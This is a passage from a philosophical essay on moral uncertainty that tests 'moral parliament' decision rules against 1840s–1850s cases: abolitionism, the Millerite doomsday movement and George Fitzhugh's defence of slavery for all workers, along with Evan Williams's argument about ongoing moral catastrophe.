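Four well-known episodes can show that a kind of bargain is possible, but not how common it was. Ohio is the only one in which a group as small as 3 per cent clearly traded votes on other matters for what it wanted most. To estimate how often such a trade was available, a historian would have to look at many sessions in many states, including those in which a few anti-slavery members asked for something and got nothing.

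## Whether any rule can tell a correct minority from a fringe claim

The two Free Soil members in Ohio won repeal of most of the Black Laws because the Democrats needed their votes. If they had wanted something absurd, the Democrats would have needed their votes just as much. Delegates in a moral parliament also have bargaining power that doesn't depend on whether their view is correct, and changing the rules for voting or bargaining doesn't fix this.

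In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the rule works from a list of options, each theory's scores for them, the credence in each theory and a disagreement point. Suppose a farmer in 1844 has 5 per cent credence in a doomsday view, which holds that the world is about to end and that she must give up worldly business to prepare for it. She has 95 per cent credence in the ordinary view that she should carry on. She can run the farm as usual, sell half of it to pay for preachers, or give it all away. If the ordinary view scores these options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the doomsday view scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1, her table is the same as the 1850 parliament's except for the labels.

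The results are therefore the same. With worst-option fallbacks, the Nash rule gives an even chance that she sells half the farm. Under MEC with S at 40, she gives it all away. A trimmed average that drops 10 per cent at each end excludes the doomsday view, as it excluded abolitionism. None of these calculations uses the views' labels, so a rule that leads to freeing the slaves in one case leads to giving away the farm in the other. A rule could mention abolitionism by name, but whoever wrote it would already have decided which view was right.

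This symmetry argument applies only to views with the same numbers, and real views often have different ones. For example, abolitionists can trade on other issues, while supporters of the worm view can't. But a crank who cares about only one issue can also trade on the others.

The person has to look beyond the rule to favour the abolitionists over a crank she finds equally credible. She can examine the credences and scores more carefully, limit what the parliament may decide, or take steps outside the vote, such as gathering evidence.

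### Three unpopular views

One way to examine the inputs to a moral parliament is to ask which claims deserve attention. The four tests below are an informal attempt to answer that, not an established method, and historians could dispute the results. The tests are easiest to judge on real views, such as abolitionism and the many views that competed with it in the 1840s and 1850s.

William Miller, a farmer and lay preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would soon return and the world would end. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, he announced in January 1843 that this would happen by 21 March 1844. When that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October. The usual estimate is that about 50,000 people believed him, though EGW Writings, an Adventist site, traces the figure to Miller himself. That would be about 0.3 per cent of the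 population, the same as the Liberty Party's share of the vote in 1840. A parliament with seats based on headcounts would have given the two movements equal weight.

The Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh, in *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* (1857), defended slavery as a system suitable for white workers as well as black ones. He thought that about nineteen people in twenty had "a natural and inalienable right to be slaves", because they needed masters to look after them. In an earlier book, *Sociology for the South*, he called slavery the best form of socialism.

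Sources disagree about how unusual Fitzhugh was. Teaching American History's *Sociology for the South* describes his work as widely accepted in much of the South. An encyclopedia article, also called *Sociology for the South*, reports that the standard proslavery anthology of 1860 left him out because his views seemed needlessly eccentric and extreme. Both could be right, since many Southerners shared his belief that slavery was good for black people but did not want to extend it to white workers. The fringe claim to test is that slavery should extend to white workers.

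Reputation would not have separated abolitionism from Millerism. According to Emerging Civil War's *Book Review* (2026) of Kevin Burton's history of the Millerites, defenders of slavery linked the two and treated both as delusions. Fitzhugh did the same, and added Mormons, Shakers and people who claimed to talk to spirits. The movements did overlap, and Joshua Himes, whom Adventist Peace Fellowship's *Joshua V. Himes* describes as Miller's chief publicist, was also a committed abolitionist. Spectrum (2007) quotes the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison, who admired Himes but called him "the victim of an absurd theory". Garrison, whom many people considered a crank himself, judged the two ideas separately. Someone who rejected both ideas because some people held both would have been wrong about slavery.

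### Countable victims

A minority may claim that a familiar kind of wrong is being done to a known number of people, or it may claim stakes that nobody can check. Abolitionists in 1850 made the first kind of claim. Nearly everyone agreed that it was wrong to whip an innocent man or sell his children. Abolitionists said it was also wrong when the man was a slave, and the census had counted the slaves.

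This helps estimate S. If the majority view counts only the owners' losses, S is roughly how many times worse a life in slavery is than losing the price of one slave, because the number of slaves cancels out. A person can consider whether S is above 34, the threshold for immediate abolition, without any theory of infinite value.

In *Origins of Millerite Separatism*, Taylor describes how the Millerite preacher Charles Fitch told believers to leave their churches or expect damnation. No number of ordinary wrongs adds up to eternal punishment, so the farmer cannot check the figure, and under MEC any credence above zero could be enough.

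Fitzhugh, however, passes the test. He wrote about hunger, overwork and homelessness among English workers, and took much of his evidence from British journals and parliamentary inquiries. His premises were partly true, and the victims could be counted just as the slaves could.

The test also depends on who counts as a victim. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) notes that Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the yearly slaughter is as bad as killing a million people. The same calculation works for worms with a smaller fraction. A slaveholder could also have reduced the abolitionists' total by applying a fraction to slaves. The choice of fraction therefore settles most of the moral question.

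### Testimony from the people affected

Abolitionists could point to the testimony of slaves, former slaves and other witnesses. Angelina Grimké, who came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, co-wrote *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), which Adventist Peace Fellowship's *Angelina & Sarah Grimké* describes as documenting the brutal realities of slavery. The Millerites had no comparable witnesses, because the harm they predicted had not happened to anyone.

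Testimony from English workers supported half of Fitzhugh's argument. They said they were hungry and exhausted, but they weren't asking to be slaves. To support his remedy, he reprinted an anonymous magazine article proposing to enslave everyone in England who had no property. Its writer offers his own wish not to be enslaved as proof that he is disinterested. The article reads like satire, but Fitzhugh introduced it as pointing out "the only feasible remedy" for English poverty. Documenting the American South's *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* summarises his claim that American slaves were happy and free, but many of them had said otherwise. The test therefore works better on Fitzhugh if it covers whether the people affected want the proposed change, as well as whether they are suffering.

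Slaveholders could also testify that abolition would ruin them. Many sincerely believed it, and some were right. Someone who listened to both sides would still have to decide how a lost fortune compares with a life in slavery.

Victims who can't speak are a bigger problem. In a deliberately strange example, Williams considers that the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain might let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a second mind in the other, rather than unite them in a single mind as most people assume. If so, there are about 300 million enslaved minds in the United States, one in each head. Slavery is a familiar wrong and these victims could be counted, but none of them could tell us about it. Their silence is no evidence against the hypothesis, because they would also be silent if it were true. Pigs can't argue their case either, and the claim that their suffering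 matters is much more plausible.

### Independent arguments

A conclusion is more credible if people reach it from different starting points. Some abolitionists argued from scripture, some from natural rights and others from the harm slavery did. Suppose someone begins with 5 per cent credence in abolitionism and finds three independent arguments, each of which is three times as likely to look convincing if abolitionism is correct. The odds rise from 5:95 to 135:95, which is a credence of about 59 per cent. If all three arguments come from the same source, they count as one and her credence rises only to about 14 per cent. The right figure in 1850 was probably somewhere between the two, since abolitionists read one another's work.

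Miller's date depended on a chain of assumptions about biblical prophecy. For example, he read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years and counted them from 457 BC. If either step was wrong, so was the date. Each assumption in a chain of reasoning adds another way to be mistaken, even though a long chain can look like a lot of evidence.

Fitzhugh claimed impressive independent support. He wrote that the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle had begun attacking free society when he did. He also reported that he bought Aristotle's *Politics* after developing his theory and found the same illustrations in it, and even the same words. But Aristotle's ideas had circulated for two thousand years, so Fitzhugh could have absorbed them without reading the book. Several of the writers he cited agreed with him only that free society was failing. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley, for instance, proposed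 communal living rather than slavery as the remedy.

This test can reject correct new ideas, because new ideas often begin with a single argument. Someone who waits for several schools of thought to agree will usually reach the right conclusion late. Supporters of a popular mistake also have more time and people to invent arguments for it, as defenders of slavery did.

### Cheap and reversible demands

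Acting on a view is less risky if it requires little and the person can change course later. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2026) describes how some Millerites gave away their property or let their crops go to ruin before 22 October 1844. The farmer could have gone to prayer meetings that autumn but kept the farm and harvested the crops. By 23 October, she would have lost only some free time. Fitzhugh's plan was much riskier because it required enslaving most people, who would then have had little power to reverse it.

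But abolition was also expensive. Williams says that Southerners "were not wrong" to complain that it would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. Their mistake was to think those harms could outweigh ending slavery. A rule that accepted only demands requiring little sacrifice would have rejected the correct view for the same reason slaveholders did.

Reversibility helps abolition more. A government that frees someone by mistake can pay the owner later, with interest, but it can't return 20 years to a person it should have freed. So someone who is unsure has a reason to free the slaves first and argue about payment afterwards. The Millerites could make a similar argument, though, because damnation is permanent and the farmer could earn another farm. Supporters of a view with unbounded stakes can nearly always claim that delay is the irreversible choice.

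A rule that favors views because they demand little would also let in too many fringe claims. If a thousand religions each asked for a minute of prayer a day, each request would be small, but meeting all of them would take nearly 17 hours a day.

### Using the tests together

| Test | Abolitionism | Millerites | Fitzhugh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar wrongs and countable victims | Yes | No | Yes |
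| Testimony from those affected | Yes | No | About poverty, but not for slavery |
| Independent arguments | Several, partly shared | Mostly one chain | About the problem, less about the remedy |
| Cheap and reversible | Costly, but money could repay owners | Ruinous for those who gave up their farms | Neither |

Abolitionism does best overall, but this is weak evidence that the tests work, because anyone choosing them today already knows that slavery was wrong. A slaveholder in 1850 might have tested whether a view threatened social order or contradicted the Bible, and abolitionism would have done badly on those tests.

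The tests might also have failed on earlier abolitionists. In 1738, Benjamin Lay stood up at a meeting of his fellow Quakers and plunged a sword into a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, which spattered the people around him. He told them that this was what slaveholding amounted to. He called slaveholding Quakers apostates, and the Quakers disowned him. Someone who knew only that performance would have heard a religious threat from a very strange man. Another 20 years passed before Philadelphia's Quakers began disciplining members who bought or sold slaves.

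If testimony and independent arguments have already raised a person's credence in a view, giving it extra influence for passing the tests counts the same evidence twice. The extra influence may still be justified if she knows she tends to underrate unfamiliar views, but she would need some idea of by how much.

She could avoid this by using a test to decide how to treat a view's stakes instead. Suppose she caps S at 10 for any view without countable victims. Abolitionism keeps its S of 40 and wins immediate abolition. The doomsday view has the same credence, but its S falls to 10 and the farmer sells only half the farm. The cap breaks the symmetry because it uses a fact about each view that wasn't an input to MEC. She would have to lower the cap below 3.8 to save the whole farm, and it wouldn't apply to Fitzhugh's view.

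### Fifteen unlikely mistakes

Williams argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it, meaning a serious, large-scale wrong for which many of its members share the blame. His approach doesn't require picking out the correct minority.

One of Williams's arguments is historical. Nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that ours is the first generation to get everything right. Such a generation would most likely have had parents who got nearly everything right, and Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

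His other argument relies on probability. Suppose there are 15 independent practices, such as how we treat prisoners, animals and the world's poor, and we are 95 per cent confident in each case that the practice isn't a moral catastrophe. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic.

If 15 moral parliaments each give 5 of their 100 delegates to an unpopular view with a 5 per cent chance of being correct, and the majority wins every vote, then at least one of the defeated views is probably correct. But giving in to all 15 minorities would be a mistake in more than 14 cases on average. The argument is a good reason to worry about ignoring small minorities in general, but it doesn't show which one to follow.

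The 46 per cent figure also assumes that the 15 possible mistakes are independent. Williams thinks many of them exclude each other. For example, we might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. If all 15 were mutually exclusive, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 54 to 75 per cent. But if the mistakes tended to occur together, the chance could be as low as 5 per cent. A forum post with the same title as Williams's paper endorses his arguments, though its writer mostly believes the conclusion because he already considers factory farming a catastrophe. Williams, however, asks readers to set aside the catastrophes they already recognise and consider what they might have missed.

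He sees little hope in hedging against each possible mistake separately. Fighting fewer wars might mean abandoning oppressed people, money spent on one danger isn't available for another, and nobody can hedge against a wrong nobody has thought of. So he recommends preparing for all of them at once by getting better at finding moral mistakes and correcting them quickly.

### A duty to investigate

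Investigation can distinguish between two views with the same numbers because the evidence may turn out differently for each. The farmer can wait until 23 October. Someone unsure about slavery can read the accounts of people who escaped it.

In the 1850 example, suppose S is 3, which is slightly too low for MEC to choose gradual emancipation. The person can hold an inquiry that has an 80 per cent chance of supporting the abolitionists if they are right and a 10 per cent chance if they are wrong. If it supports them, her credence in their view rises from 5 to about 30 per cent and she chooses gradual emancipation. The chance that they are right and the inquiry supports them is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and in that case she gains 1.5 majority units. The chance that they are wrong and the inquiry still supports them is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and in that case she loses 0.1 units. The inquiry is therefore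 worth 0.06 − 0.0095, or about 0.05 units. She should hold it unless doing so would lose more than about 5 per cent of what the majority has at stake.

A doomsday view with the same numbers would deserve an inquiry too, but a wasted inquiry is a much smaller loss than a wasted farm. The duty to inquire still needs a budget, since large enough stakes could justify endless research. It also needs a deadline, or Congress could study slavery indefinitely instead of ending it. And it can't require answering everyone who asks. Fitzhugh, for example, wrote to Garrison that he would treat silence as an admission that his own charges were true.

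Williams would sacrifice a great deal for moral and scientific progress. He compares this to fighting a war, and suggests considering more austere lives, less privacy, schools that concentrate on the most talented children, and medicine that does more to keep people productive and less to prolong the lives of the old. He would not recommend these measures for the recognised benefits of research alone, and admits that future generations might have to reverse them. These measures could well be the kind of mistake he fears. Old people would suffer a definite loss for the sake of victims nobody has identified, and more research might do little good if, as Anderson argues, power biases the people who interpret it.

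### Rights outside the bargain

A parliament could also protect some rights so that no majority can bargain them away. If these include a right not to be enslaved, the 1850 ballot can't offer keeping slavery or gradual emancipation, which would leave some people enslaved for years. Immediate abolition is then the only option left, so the abolitionists win without a vote.

If a rule puts some rights beyond the reach of bargaining, someone has to choose them, and that choice may protect the wrong side. Many Americans in 1850 would have included property. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process.

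Rights to speak, petition, testify and leave are a more modest choice. A person can support them without having decided whether slavery is wrong, and if she has decided wrongly, they help others correct her. They would protect Miller's sermons as well as Garrison's newspaper, but that is a small drawback. They wouldn't have freed anyone by themselves, although a real right to leave would have been close to freedom.

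### Keeping decisions open

Because finding a mistake is of little use if nobody can correct it, Williams wants societies to save money for moral emergencies, including compensation for people they have wronged, and to avoid arrangements that are hard to change. For example, a town that people can cross only by car would need almost complete rebuilding if its residents found a strong moral reason to give up cars.

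Williams's main legal example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to persuade the slave states not to leave the Union. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have given it that power. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have rejected the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

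He recommends sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier policies, and a sunset clause is one possible answer. It would not help the 5 abolitionists immediately, because the 95 would renew slavery every time. But if new evidence raised the number of abolitionists to 60, slavery would end at the next renewal vote without anyone having to put repeal on the agenda.

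The same clause would be dangerous if it applied to every law, because emancipation would also lapse unless legislators renewed it. Williams criticises the Eighteenth Amendment for banning alcohol outright instead of giving Congress the power to do so, because later majorities who knew more about the effects couldn't simply change the law. But the Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in 1865, also imposed a ban that ordinary majorities couldn't lift, and few people would now want Congress to have the power to bring slavery back.

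One could require renewal only for laws that take away people's basic freedoms, since the people who lose them can't recover the lost years. Slavery would then lapse unless renewed, while emancipation would remain in force. Slaveholders would reply that emancipation takes away their freedom to use their property. The person in 1850 would have to reject that reply for the clause to favour the abolitionists, but she could do so while still giving the abolitionist view only 5 delegates. She would need to accept only that losing one's liberty is harder to undo than losing money.
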